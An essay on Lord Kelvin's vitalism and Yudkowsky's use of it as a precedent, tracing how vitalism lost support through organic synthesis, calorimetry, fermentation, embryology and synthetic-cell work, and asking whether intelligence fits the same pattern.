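# Kelvin and Vitalism as a Precedent for Treating Intelligence as Mysterious

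## Yudkowsky's essay and what Kelvin said about life

Vitalism is a family of views that living things depend on something beyond the physics and chemistry of non-living matter. Vitalists called this a vital force or vital principle. Mechanism is the opposing view that physics and chemistry can explain life completely. Biologists, chemists and philosophers argued over the two from the eighteenth century into the twentieth. Mechanism won, and people now cite vitalism mostly as a cautionary example.

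Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of artificial intelligence, gave a widely read version of that story in his short 2007 essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*. The essay is about how people mistake their own ignorance for a mystery in the world. Its main example is three quotations from Lord Kelvin (William Thomson until he became a peer in 1892), the Glasgow physicist who helped found thermodynamics. People have since used the example as a precedent, reasoning that scientists will explain intelligence because they explained life, which also once seemed beyond the reach of science. The essay itself never mentions intelligence, artificial or human; that application comes from Yudkowsky's other posts and from his readers. The strength of the precedent depends partly on whether Kelvin made the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to him, and he did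 make some of it.

### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky begins with a person who looks at their own hand and knows nothing of cells, biochemistry or DNA. They know from dissection that the hand contains muscles, but not why muscles move instead of lying still like clay. The vitalist tells them that a special something pervades living matter and moves it. Yudkowsky calls this "élan vital" and uses the term for vital forces of every kind. The term was not Kelvin's. The French philosopher Henri Bergson introduced it in 1907, after all three of the statements that Yudkowsky quotes.

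Yudkowsky objects that "élan vital" predicts nothing. Someone who has learned the term still cannot tell, without having felt a living hand, whether it gives off heat or absorbs it. The term fits either result equally well, and would fit anything else the hand might do. He calls it a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy, meaning one that spreads its probability as evenly as possible over the outcomes. Such a hypothesis becomes less likely relative to any rival that gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Suppose the hand can only be warm or cold. Under the vital-force hypothesis, each outcome has a probability of 0.5, while a chemist who thinks that the body slowly burns its food might give warmth a probability of 0.95. If the hand is warm, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in the chemist's favour by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Ten independent successes like this would multiply them about 600-fold.

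Yudkowsky then argues that mystery is a fact about a person's state of mind, not a property of the thing the person doesn't understand. On his account, the vitalists invented a substance to fill a gap in their knowledge, as chemists had done when they explained fire by a substance called phlogiston. The physician in a Molière comedy does the same when he explains a sleeping drug by its "dormitive potency". Worse, Yudkowsky says, the vitalists grew proud of not knowing. They declared life a mystery beyond all science, and their pride made them slow to give the mystery up when evidence arrived.

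He ends with four signs of what he calls a mysterious answer:

- It acts as a curiosity-stopper: it ends the inquiry without helping anyone to predict what they will observe.
- It has no moving parts. The explanation is a single blank substance or force, with no account of why it behaves as it does.
- The people who offer it cherish their ignorance, and speak proudly of how the phenomenon defeats ordinary science.
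- The phenomenon is just as inexplicable after the answer as it was before.

### Food, heat and the will in 1852

The earliest of the three quotations comes from *On the Mechanical Action of Radiant Heat or Light*, a paper that Kelvin gave to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in February 1852 and reprinted in his *Mathematical and Physical Papers* (1882). In the two sentences Yudkowsky quotes, Kelvin says that each of us learns from consciousness that the body's means of movement are partly subject to our will, and that living creatures therefore appear able to apply forces directly to certain particles inside their bodies. The argument leading up to these sentences is very different from what they suggest on their own, which is that Kelvin thought will powers the body.

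Kelvin asks whether animals can set matter in motion "in virtue of an inherent power of producing mechanical effect", and answers no. Warmth and movement both come from the chemical action of food, mainly its slow combination with oxygen. He then does the accounts. Whatever energy the chemical action releases must come out either as heat or as mechanical work:

chemical energy released = heat given off + work done

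An animal that climbs a hill does work against gravity, so the same food yields less heat, by exactly the heat equivalent of that work. Kelvin inferred that an animal would be noticeably less warm going uphill than going downhill if it did not breathe harder on the way up. Real climbers get hot because harder breathing brings in more oxygen and burns more food. Kelvin also estimated how a day's energy divides between heat and work, using a figure from the physicist James Joule for a horse and his own "very imperfect data" for a man who walks uphill for eight hours or works a pump for six.

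Kelvin could have told Yudkowsky's ignorant observer that a living hand gives off heat, and how the amount would change when the hand did work. The German chemist Justus Liebig could also have told them about the heat, which he traced to the action between food and the oxygen that blood carries round the body. Kelvin later cited Liebig as a fellow doubter that chemical forces alone could make grass grow. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that both men got the prediction from chemistry and that the vital principle contributed nothing to it. That answer supports his point about the principle, but not his picture of vitalists as people who were content to know nothing about the hand.

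In the 1852 paper, Kelvin was making a technical point about energy when he wrote that the animal body probably "does not act as a thermodynamic engine". Another of Yudkowsky's quotations opens with this opinion and continues, after an ellipsis, with the claim that life lies infinitely beyond scientific inquiry, which makes the phrase look like an exemption of living things from physics. A thermodynamic engine, such as a steam engine, first turns its fuel into heat and then turns part of the heat into work. Kelvin thought that in an animal some of the chemical energy becomes work without ever becoming heat, very probably by electrical means. In his *Life of Lord Kelvin* (1910), Silvanus Thompson gives an electric motor as the comparison. Muscle does skip the heat stage, so Kelvin was right on the main point.

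Kelvin concluded from introspection that the will directs the body's movements, whatever the mechanism, but he never claimed that it supplies energy. He wrote that certainty about how the body turns chemical action into movement would need more experiments than anyone had yet done, which reads as an invitation to research. Two months later, in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852), he added that living matter, even under the control of a will, probably never reverses the general tendency of energy to run down into forms from which nobody can get work.

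This put Kelvin at odds with an older vitalism that treated vital force as a source of power. The chemist Edward Frankland recalled in *On the Source of Muscular Power* (1866) that twenty years earlier, few philosophers would have hesitated to say that vital force drives muscles. He thought that nobody with any knowledge of physical science would still say so. Kelvin had taken the same position as Frankland since 1852.

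### "Hitherto entered on"

Yudkowsky's essay relies mainly on the quotation in which Kelvin uses the word "infinitely". Yudkowsky cites it from a collection of 1894, but Thompson traces it to the *Fortnightly Review* of March 1892. Kelvin wrote there that the influence of life on matter is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky mockingly paraphrases this as the claim that the secret of life is infinitely beyond the reach of science, leaving out "hitherto entered on". A reader objected in the comments that Kelvin had spoken only of inquiry up to his own day and had left the future open. Someone replied that "infinitely" leaves very little open, and pointed to Kelvin's next sentence, where he calls the effects of life "infinitely different from any possible result of the fortuitous concourse of atoms".

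The reader was right about Kelvin's words, and the paraphrase is unfair to them. But "hitherto" softens his claim less than it seems to, because "any possible result" isn't limited to the science of his day. In 1874, in *The Kinetic Theory of the Dissipation of Energy*, Kelvin had already written, without a "hitherto", that the phenomena of life "infinitely transcend human science". Near the end of his life he dictated a note calling the way life is bound up with matter "infinitely too complex for the human mind to understand". He probably held two attitudes at once. He was hopeful about the energy of living bodies, and on Thompson's account he allowed that physics might one day cover it in full, but he thought that what directs living matter, and how it first arose, were beyond the reach of science.

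Kelvin based this view on probability. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones because the reverse is extremely improbable among enormous numbers of atoms moving at random. Kelvin accepted this as the foundation of the second law of thermodynamics. If unguided atoms behave this way, then something else seems to be at work in a seed that gives rise to generation after generation of plants. This is a strong argument against the idea that a plant might form in one lucky collision, but a much weaker one against Darwin's theory, in which small chance variations accumulate because some of their carriers survive and breed. Kelvin excluded that option in 1903, when he told an audience that there was nothing between belief in a creative power and the theory that atoms meet by chance.

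### The speech of 1903 and its critics

On 1 May 1903, the Reverend Professor Henslow lectured on present-day rationalism at University College London, as part of a course on Christian apologetics. Kelvin, aged 78, gave the vote of thanks. He said that science "positively affirms creative power", and that modern biologists were coming back to a belief in something beyond gravitational, chemical and physical forces, "and that unknown thing is a vital principle". Yudkowsky quotes the remark about biologists without mentioning that it comes from a short religious speech.

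The next day Kelvin wrote to *The Times* to withdraw the word "crystal" from its report of his remarks. The newspaper had him ridiculing the idea that atoms could fall together of their own accord into a crystal, a sprig of moss, a microbe or an animal. Kelvin wrote that a chance meeting of atoms was a fair enough description of a crystal, and was absurd only for living things. He added that on a country walk forty years before, he had asked Liebig whether the grass and flowers around them grew by mere chemical forces. Liebig answered that they could no more do so than a botany book describing them could. Kelvin closed by calling every act of free will a miracle to physics, chemistry and mathematics.

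Several scientists replied in the same columns. The zoologist Ray Lankester denied that any modern biologist showed signs of coming to believe in a vital principle. This was slightly overstated, since the German botanist Johannes Reinke was an exception, but it answered the factual half of Kelvin's remark. The physiologist John Burdon-Sanderson pointed out that Hermann von Helmholtz had long since put an end to the old vitalism. W. H. Mallock questioned whether humans have free will, which Kelvin had assumed. According to the Auckland Star's editorial *Life and Natural Law* (1903), the statistician Karl Pearson told Kelvin to leave "emotional theological belief" and argue biology with biologists. *The Times* sided with Kelvin, arguing that a directive power might work through the methods Darwin had described.

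William Thiselton-Dyer, the director of Kew Gardens, made the most searching reply. He argued that if a vital principle accounts for growth, it must be measurable like any other force. It would then be either another form of physical energy, which would make Liebig's denial pointless, or something else, which would exempt organisms from the conservation of energy.

Thompson thought that this missed the difference between Kelvin's vitalism and the old kind, because directing a force need not use any energy. He was right about the physics, since a force at right angles to a body's motion turns the body without doing work on it, as the Sun's pull does to a planet in a circular orbit. Kelvin's principle could therefore steer particles without adding or removing energy. This gets Kelvin out of the dilemma, but it also means that nobody could detect his principle by measuring heat and work, the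 measurements that had discredited the old vitalism. The principle would still push particles off the paths set by the known forces, so it remained a claim about physics, though no one in 1903 could follow single particles through a living body.

Kelvin did not answer his critics, but he returned to the subject in October 1904, when he presented the prizes at the medical school of St George's Hospital in London. He granted that chemists could now make sugar and alcohol from the elements, and could make anything that crystallises, but he said they would never make a cell. He told the students not to let newspapers persuade them otherwise, because "no artificial process whatever can make living matter out of dead".

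This speech reveals a problem with the essay's chronology. Yudkowsky writes that Friedrich Wöhler's "later synthesis of urea" was a major blow to vitalism. Wöhler published it in 1828, when Kelvin was a small child who had not yet written anything about life. Yudkowsky may have meant later than the beginnings of vitalism, but his sentence comes just below the Kelvin quotations, so readers could easily think he meant later than Kelvin's remarks. Kelvin knew that chemists could copy the products of life, and he drew his line between crystals and cells.

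### Kelvin and the four signs

The charge that the explanation has no moving parts fits Kelvin best. In 1903 he called the vital principle an unknown thing, and he did not explain why it should act in a seed and be absent from a crystal, or how it picks one particle over another. His answer also leaves the mystery unsolved, as he admitted when he told his audience that "we are all agnostics" about this unknown object.

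There is strong evidence that Kelvin cherished ignorance, though some evidence points the other way. In 1897 he urged the Victoria Institute, a society for reconciling religion and science, to pause before the "mystery and miracle" of the creation of living things. In the autumn of 1903 he told Sir Edward Fry that somebody would no doubt solve the mystery of radium one day, "but the freedom of the will, that is a mystery of another kind". Yet he had no general taste for the inexplicable. He despised spiritualism, and put clairvoyance down to bad observation and fraud. In 1871 he suggested that meteorites might have brought life to Earth, an explanation by natural causes, although he insisted that life must have begun somewhere by an act of creation. In these passages he revered a creator. Yudkowsky thinks Kelvin got a "tremendous emotional kick" out of not knowing, but that is a guess about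 his motives.

Belief in a vital principle plainly did not stop Kelvin's curiosity about where an animal's heat and work come from, because he worked that out. But in fifty years he seems never to have investigated how the will moves particles. One of his claims does make a prediction, which a chemist could disprove by making a living cell out of dead matter.

That last point leads to the objection that readers of the essay pressed hardest. One reader argued that if the synthesis of urea was a major blow to vitalism, then vitalism cannot have been equally good at explaining every outcome. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, but replied that even if such doctrines fail to predict details, they all rule out one experience, "the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation". The next commenter disagreed, arguing that a theory on which living matter has a property that dead matter cannot have rules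 out a match between the two. If chemists then produce the match, the theory has made a real prediction that proved false, which is a respectable way for a theory to fail. Years later, another reader accused the essay of attacking a straw man, arguing that historical vitalists had made plenty of predictions, for example about spontaneous generation, and that scientists gave up the doctrine because those predictions were false.

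The concession weakens Yudkowsky's argument more than he allowed. If a hypothesis spreads its probability evenly, no observation can contradict it outright, and it can only lose by comparison with a better one. It is more respectable for a hypothesis to give some laboratory result a probability near zero. The vital force that Frankland remembered did this, since it implied that muscles could deliver more energy than food supplied, which anyone with a good enough apparatus could check.

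Other readers said that vitalism had been a sensible view before biochemistry and the theory of evolution, when every physical explanation on offer was hopeless. Yudkowsky agreed that it had sounded sensible. He wrote that people who forget this go on to offer the same sort of answer for the next thing that puzzles them (he had consciousness in mind). The lesson he drew was that sounding reasonable is too low a standard, and that one should insist on gains in predictive power. This is good advice, but it answers only the defense that vitalists had an excuse for an empty theory, and not the historical objection that much of vitalism was never empty. Kelvin's own version was nearly empty, because he had already given up the claims about energy that experiments could test, and the one firm prediction he kept was that no chemist would ever make a cell.

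## How vitalism lost its support

Kelvin's vital principle was a late version of a doctrine that had covered many different claims. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, lists seven of them, which vitalists rarely kept apart. Three concerned what happens inside living bodies:

- Only living tissue can make organic chemicals.
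- Only a vital factor can regulate how an organism develops.
- Living tissue is maintained by forces that do not occur outside living bodies.

Experiments could provide evidence against each of these claims. A chemist could refute the claim about chemicals by making an organic substance in a flask, even without knowing how an animal makes it. To refute the claims about development and forces, biologists had to find ordinary physical and chemical processes that produce both in the body.

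Other claims on LaPorte's list were never tested this way. Some vitalists attributed consciousness and free will to an immaterial spirit. Others said only that physiology is more than applied physics and chemistry. The French physiologist Claude Bernard held this view under the name "physical vitalism", while accepting that physics and chemistry determine what happens in the body. Many biologists still agree with him, though they no longer call the view vitalism. Ernst Mayr, for instance, remarked that nobody will find the concepts of gene or mutation in a chemistry textbook. But biologists did give up the belief in a special ingredient, piece by piece, over more than a century.

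### Wöhler's urea

In 1824 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler treated ammonia solution with cyanogen, a compound of carbon and nitrogen. He got oxalic acid, which occurs in rhubarb, and some white crystals that he could not identify. Four years later he identified the crystals as urea in *On the Artificial Production of Urea* (1828).

He was trying to make ammonium cyanate, the salt that cyanic acid should form with ammonia. In one method, he mixed silver cyanate with a solution of ammonium chloride. The silver and chlorine should separate out as a solid, leaving ammonium cyanate in the water. For larger amounts, he used lead cyanate and ammonia solution. Lead oxide separated out, and he obtained clear crystals, often more than an inch long.

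Wöhler's crystals failed every test for the salt he expected. Caustic soda should have driven off ammonia, but it drove off none. Acids should have broken up the cyanate and released carbon dioxide, but they didn't. He then wondered whether the crystals were like the bases that chemists extract from plants, so he tried a range of acids on them. Only nitric acid had any effect, producing glistening flakes. This reminded him of urea, a waste product in urine. He ran the same tests on pure urea from urine and concluded that the two substances were identical.

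Chemists knew urea only as a product of animals, so this was a surprise. It was also a surprise for chemical theory, because theory predicted a salt and urea is not one. Wöhler compared the English chemist William Prout's analysis of urea from urine with the composition he calculated for ammonium cyanate (with some water, which he assumed all ammonium salts contain):

| Element | Urea from urine, by weight | Ammonium cyanate, calculated |
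|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 46.65% | 46.78% |
| Carbon | 19.98% | 20.19% |
| Hydrogen | 6.67% | 6.59% |
| Oxygen | 26.65% | 26.24% |

The figures agree to within half a percentage point. In modern terms, both substances have one carbon atom, one oxygen, two nitrogens and four hydrogens, arranged as NH₄OCN in the salt and as CO(NH₂)₂ in urea. Chemists soon called such pairs isomers. In 1828 the idea that the same elements in the same proportions could make two different substances was still striking, and Wöhler told his former teacher, the Swedish chemist Jakob Berzelius, that he had been looking for an example.

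### The legend

The historian Peter Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, found very little evidence from the years just after Wöhler's experiment of the story that most chemistry students now learn. In that story, everyone believed that only a vital force could make organic substances until Wöhler refuted them with a single experiment. Ramberg also traced the story's origin.

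Wöhler boasted to Berzelius that he could make urea "without need of a kidney", and Ramberg thinks Wöhler probably saw that his result bore on vitalism, but his paper did not mention the vital force. Berzelius replied with jokes about winning immortality through urine, and found it odd that a salt had lost all its salt-like character. Nine years later, Berzelius wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry for the third edition of his textbook. In it he described a vital force that lay entirely outside the inorganic elements and did not mention urea.

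People who wanted to keep the vital force could dispute what Wöhler's experiment showed. The physiologist Johannes Müller accepted that Wöhler had made urea but doubted that urea was truly organic (LaPorte credits Berzelius with the same doubt). LaPorte also notes that Wöhler had got his cyanate from animal horn, so something organic might have survived in it. Wöhler himself raised this objection in his letter to Berzelius, apparently to mock anyone who would make it. Historians and chemists were still arguing about the point in the 1960s, although Carl Scheele had prepared both ingredients from inorganic materials long before the experiment.

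The earliest printed version of the legend that Ramberg found is in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry, which began to appear in 1843. Kopp wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic bodies, which is a weaker claim than that he had destroyed the vital force. Kopp may well have heard the story from Wöhler or Liebig, in which case it preserves something of what Wöhler privately believed. Hermann Kolbe, a student of Wöhler's, expanded the story in an 1854 textbook. By 1931 the popular writer Bernard Jaffe had made Wöhler a crusader who tried repeatedly to overthrow vitalism until "the miracle happened". Ramberg checked 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996, and 30 of them mentioned Wöhler and urea. Yudkowsky's description of the synthesis as a major blow to vitalism belongs to this tradition.

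The claim that only living tissue makes organic chemicals collapsed only after a series of syntheses. In 1845 Kolbe made acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from materials that no one could trace to an organism. He combined carbon and sulphur into carbon disulphide, then replaced the sulphur with chlorine. After several more steps he obtained trichloroacetic acid, and he used an electric current to replace its chlorine with hydrogen. In the 1850s and 1860s Marcellin Berthelot in Paris pursued such syntheses systematically. He made formic acid from carbon monoxide and potash, alcohol from ethylene, and acetylene directly from carbon and hydrogen in an electric arc. He set out his aim in a treatise of 1860, which was to rid chemistry of the vital force.

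After that, vitalists made smaller claims. Chemists already distinguished "organic" substances from "organized" bodies, meaning whole plants and animals, so vitalists could respectably limit their claims to organized bodies. The historian Timothy Lipman pointed out this distinction in the 1960s, and Ramberg uses it to explain why a synthesis of urea could not have settled the matter. Kelvin made much the same distinction when he contrasted crystals with cells.

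### Special forces

Vitalists disagreed about what a vital force was. The anatomist Xavier Bichat, who died in 1802, thought vital forces were natural forces like gravity. Liebig thought ordinary chemistry could explain a process such as digestion, but that a vital force had to regulate it. LaPorte stresses that neither man believed in a spirit. Both made claims about which forces exist in organisms, and further research could prove those claims wrong.

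A vital force that supplied energy, like the one Frankland remembered, would make an animal release more energy than it got from its food. Early measurements left this possibility open. In the 1820s César Despretz and Pierre Dulong in France measured the heat that animals gave off and compared it with the heat calculated from their breathing. The slow burning of food seemed to account for only about 70 to 90 per cent of the total. Part of the shortfall came from inaccurate values for the heat that carbon and hydrogen release when they burn.

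In 1894 the German physiologist Max Rubner showed that the protein and fat a dog burned could account for almost all its heat. He kept the dog in a chamber that measured its heat, and analysed its urine, faeces and breath. He used the nitrogen and carbon in them to calculate how much protein and fat the dog had burned, and from that how much heat it should have produced. He did this while the dog fasted and while it ate meat, fat or a mixture of the two. Over 45 days in all, the calculated and measured heat differed by less than half a per cent, so a vital source of warmth could have contributed almost nothing.

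Rubner's dog did almost no work, so his balance tested only the heat side of the equation Kelvin had written in 1852. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict, at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, measured work as well as heat. Their volunteers lived for days in a sealed metal chamber, and in some experiments they pedalled a stationary bicycle that drove a small dynamo, which let the experimenters measure the work as electricity. On average, heat and work together matched the energy from the food to well within one per cent.

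Fermentation was a harder case for mechanists, because the evidence at first favoured the vitalists. In the late 1850s Louis Pasteur showed that living yeast turns sugar into alcohol, and he argued that the process could not happen without living cells. Liebig, although he believed in a vital force, insisted that fermentation was simply chemical decomposition. As LaPorte says, organisms did cause the fermentation Pasteur studied, but he was wrong to think that only a living ferment could cause it.

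In 1897, Eduard Buchner showed, more or less by accident, that sugar can ferment into alcohol without living cells. He ground yeast with quartz sand and a powdery earth to break open the cells, squeezed out the juice in a hydraulic press, and added sugar to stop it from spoiling. The juice had no living cells in it, but it began to give off carbon dioxide and turn the sugar into alcohol. Buchner attributed this to a substance he called zymase, which later chemists found to be a set of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells.

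A stubborn vitalist could still object that living yeast had made the enzymes, just as a living animal had grown the horn used to make Wöhler's cyanate. Hardly anyone was still waiting for an answer in 1969, when two American teams finally disposed of that objection by building a working enzyme, ribonuclease, out of amino acids.

### Driesch's sea urchins

The strongest scientific case for vitalism came from embryos. In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. Roux took this as support for a mechanical theory in which cell division shares out the hereditary parts of the fertilised egg, and each cell develops according to the parts it receives.

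Hans Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins in 1891, but he separated the two cells instead of killing one. Each grew into a complete larva of half the normal size. Cells from the four-cell stage could also form whole animals. (Roux's result turned out to depend on the dead cell, which he had left attached. When J. F. McClendon removed one cell of a frog embryo completely in 1910, the other could form a whole embryo.)

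Driesch spent several years looking for a mechanical explanation before deciding that there couldn't be one. If the egg contained a machine, with one part that built the left side of the animal and another that built the right, cutting the egg in two should leave half a machine in each piece. Driesch knew of no machine that could be cut in two and leave a whole machine in each piece. The egg's history was another difficulty for the machine explanation, since a single early cell gives rise to all the eggs in an ovary, and each of those can produce a complete animal. He concluded that physics and chemistry only partly determine development, and that an immaterial factor determines the rest. He called this factor entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle.

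The weak point was Driesch's assumption, which Roux shared, that cell division would split the machine between the daughter cells. Cells actually copy their hereditary material before they divide, so each daughter cell gets a full set. Theodor Boveri found evidence for this in 1902, again with sea urchins. He fertilised eggs with two sperm at once, which distributed the chromosomes unevenly among the daughter cells, and most of the embryos developed abnormally. A cell evidently needed the right set of chromosomes, which normal division supplied. After 1953 the structure of DNA showed how a molecule could be copied, with each of its two strands serving as the pattern for a new partner.

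This explains how half an embryo can keep all its instructions, but not how cells with the same instructions come to do different things. They do so largely by responding to one another. *Deciphering animal development through proteomics* recounts the classic experiment, for which Hans Spemann received the Nobel Prize in 1935. He and Hilde Mangold moved a small piece from the back of one early embryo to the belly of another. The second embryo grew an extra body axis, like a conjoined twin, formed partly from the host's own cells, so the graft must have changed what those cells became. Biologists later identified many of the molecules that carry signals between cells and the genes they switch on or off. A cell that has lost its neighbour also loses the neighbour's signals, and can behave like a whole egg again.

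Development also depends on materials in the egg. The first two divisions of a sea-urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each of the four cells gets some of every material. In the 1930s Sven Hörstadius cut embryos across the middle, and the upper half typically formed a hollow ball with no gut. A mechanist could attribute this to the materials the upper half lacked, but a vitalist had no obvious explanation for why an immaterial agent that could make up for any loss would fail there.

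*Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* (2025) describes the molecular basis of Driesch's result as still poorly understood. LaPorte points out that few biologists followed Driesch even when they had no mechanism to replace his entelechy. They seem to have abandoned it because mechanical explanations kept improving and entelechy suggested no further research. That is a sensible reason to drop a research programme, but it counts less strongly against vitalism than Rubner's and Buchner's experiments, which contradicted definite claims.

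### Making a cell

Kelvin's remaining prediction, made in 1904, was that nobody would ever make a living cell out of dead matter. Two famous experiments with synthetic genomes do not refute it, because in both a living bacterium supplied everything except the DNA. *Rewriting the blueprint of life by synthetic genomics and genome engineering* describes how, in 2010, Daniel Gibson and colleagues assembled a bacterial genome of 1.08 million DNA letters from 1,078 synthetic pieces. They transplanted it into a cell of a closely related species, which then lived and reproduced under the new genome. In 2016 the same institute, JCVI, produced a stripped-down version with 473 genes, and its *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell* lists 149 of them as having no known function.

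In March 2026 the institute reported an experiment that came closer to Kelvin's wording. *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes* (Seidel, Assad-Garcia et al., 2026) describes killing bacteria with a drug that locks the strands of their DNA together, then reviving them with a synthetic genome. But "dead" here means that the cells could no longer reproduce. They still had intact membranes and protein-making machinery, which living bacteria had built.

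In July 2026, Kate Adamala's team at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which they had built from separate molecules rather than from an existing cell. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes how the team enclosed a small genome in a fatty membrane, along with a system for copying DNA and a commercial kit of 36 enzymes for reading genes and making proteins. The genome has no genes for metabolism, so the researchers deliver sugar, fats, enzymes and ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) in separate bubbles. A protein on the cell's surface makes the bubbles fuse with the cell, which then grows. Natural cells divide using an internal scaffold that nobody had managed to reproduce, so the team found a way to make proteins crowd onto the membrane until it bends and splits.

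According to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* (2026), the advance over earlier attempts is that the cell's own DNA encodes the proteins for both feeding and division. When the team altered the DNA of some cells, the ones that grew bigger also left more daughter cells, which is selection. But the researchers had to supply the variation because the enzyme that copies the DNA makes too few mistakes.

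Adamala says that the cells are "obviously not living". Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (2026) reports that they falter after five rounds of division, and that only about 30 per cent of them still have the complete genome. Their ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli*, so SpudCell also faces the objection that Wöhler foresaw, that a living thing made an essential ingredient. Answering it would require building working ribosomes from scratch, which no one has done, according to Science News. A bacterial ribosome has more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, and they must fit together very precisely. Researchers have made more progress with the rest of the protein-making system. *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* (2026) lists several groups of its components that laboratories have already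 got the system to make for itself. In *Asian Roadmap for Building a Synthetic Cell* (2026), the Chinese institute iSynBio announced that more than 100 scientists from six Asian countries aim to build a single-celled organism from non-living molecules within ten years.

Kelvin's prediction has held for 122 years. This is only weak evidence for a vital principle, because a mechanist who knew how complicated a ribosome is would also have expected chemists to need a very long time. The two views differ more sharply over what should happen along the way. If living matter needs something besides its molecules, at some stage a cell with all the right parts should do nothing. Adamala's team got stuck repeatedly, but each time they solved the problem by changing a gene, a protein or a concentration.

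## Does intelligence fit the pattern of life?

The argument from life to intelligence contains four claims, and people who use it rarely separate them:

- Intelligence needs no special ingredient beyond ordinary physical processes.
- People can explain how it works.
- People can build it.
- They must explain it before they can build it.

The history of vitalism supports some of these claims much better than others. Biologists explained a great deal about living bodies and found no special ingredient in them, but nobody has yet built an organism from scratch. Chemists were making organic substances long before anyone understood how cells make them, so explanation did not always come before synthesis. Yudkowsky applied the lesson of vitalism to intelligence in several posts from 2007 and 2008, and his position on whether explanation must come first changed between them.

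### From vital force to "emergence"

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky grants that vitalism is easy to criticise in hindsight, so he turns to emergence, a current idea that he thinks has the same flaw. People usually define emergence as complex behaviour arising from the interaction of many simple parts. He had lost track of how often people told him that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it. He argues that accepting this statement doesn't help anyone predict anything new about a real mind, and that the statement shows all four signs of a mysterious answer.

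He doesn't mind people saying that one thing emerges from another if they go on to give a specific model. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics describes those interactions in detail. He objects when people offer "emerges" as the whole explanation.

That complaint is fair, but vitalists believed in an extra ingredient, the vital force, while people who call intelligence emergent usually mean that ordinary parts are enough in the right arrangement. This claim could have turned out false, so it isn't empty, even though it doesn't explain how the parts produce intelligence.

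### The calculator parable

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines people who add by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by entering sums one at a time, for numbers from zero to a hundred. Entering two hundred plus two hundred produces an error. Philosophers say the machines only simulate addition, and the best experts expect it to take at least a century to build one that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

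People propose many remedies. Some want to enter more facts, or to build a machine that learns sums by looking at apples or reading the Web. Others want to evolve an adding machine, wait for computers as powerful as the brain, or scan a brain neuron by neuron. One person proposes training neural networks that will do arithmetic without their makers ever understanding how. Some are pessimists, including one who thinks arithmetic is too hard for humans to understand.

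Adding two numbers from 0 to 100 by looking up the sum requires a table with 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and a table for numbers up to a million needs about a trillion. With carrying, the 100 sums of two single digits are enough to add numbers of any length.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who call intelligence emergent and people who call it unknowable are making the same mistake. Neither group admits that humans lack a basic insight they could gain. He thought that clever ways around the missing insight would fail: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

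One commenter replied that someone who shoots blindly at a target is still more likely to hit it than someone who doesn't shoot. Another answered that AI is a William Tell target, where a near miss could be very bad. They could both be right, since the first was arguing about whether a blind shot can hit and the second about whether it is safe to take.

### What Yudkowsky said about building without understanding

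His 2008 posts put more weight on the recklessness. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he describes a mysterious answer he gave in 1997. He had decided that morality and consciousness were too hard for humans and that consciousness must involve new physics, so someone should build a superintelligence to work it all out. He came to think that nobody should build one on an "interim understanding", because any black box could contain a trap. He writes that the alchemists poisoned themselves because they didn't know enough to see the danger. This safety warning would be pointless if nobody could build a superintelligence without understanding it.

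He draws most directly on life as a precedent in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). Stars, chemistry and life were all mysterious once, he writes, and then scientists gained insight and everything became much easier. He lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the Internet.
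3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and copy its parts.
5. Evolve an AI by simulated natural selection.

Yudkowsky says that the belief behind these plans is "not necessarily false", and that copying the brain and simulating evolution will both work eventually, although simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He doesn't say the same about neural networks. He had mocked copying the brain and simulating evolution in the parable a year earlier. So by the end of 2008 he accepted that people could build a mind they did not understand, but he still thought that without insight the work would be miserable, the hopes mostly unjustified, and a good outcome impossible to predict.

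He also used an analogy with flight, arguing that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow magically fly, and that you need the concept of lift. But the Montgolfier brothers sent up hot-air balloons in 1783 while believing that smoke provided the lift. They had seen things rise over a fire, and they could build, test and try again. In a 2012 discussion headed *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader made the general point that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform other methods.

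### How training produces abilities

The best-known AI systems today are language models, and developers build them in a way that resembles the first plan on Yudkowsky's list. A model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3 and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.1. The training program works out how the error would change if each number were slightly larger, and adjusts them all:

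new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes a rule for addition into the network, but the text contains sums, and a network that can add makes smaller errors on them, so the adjustments favour whatever arrangement of its numbers does the adding. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

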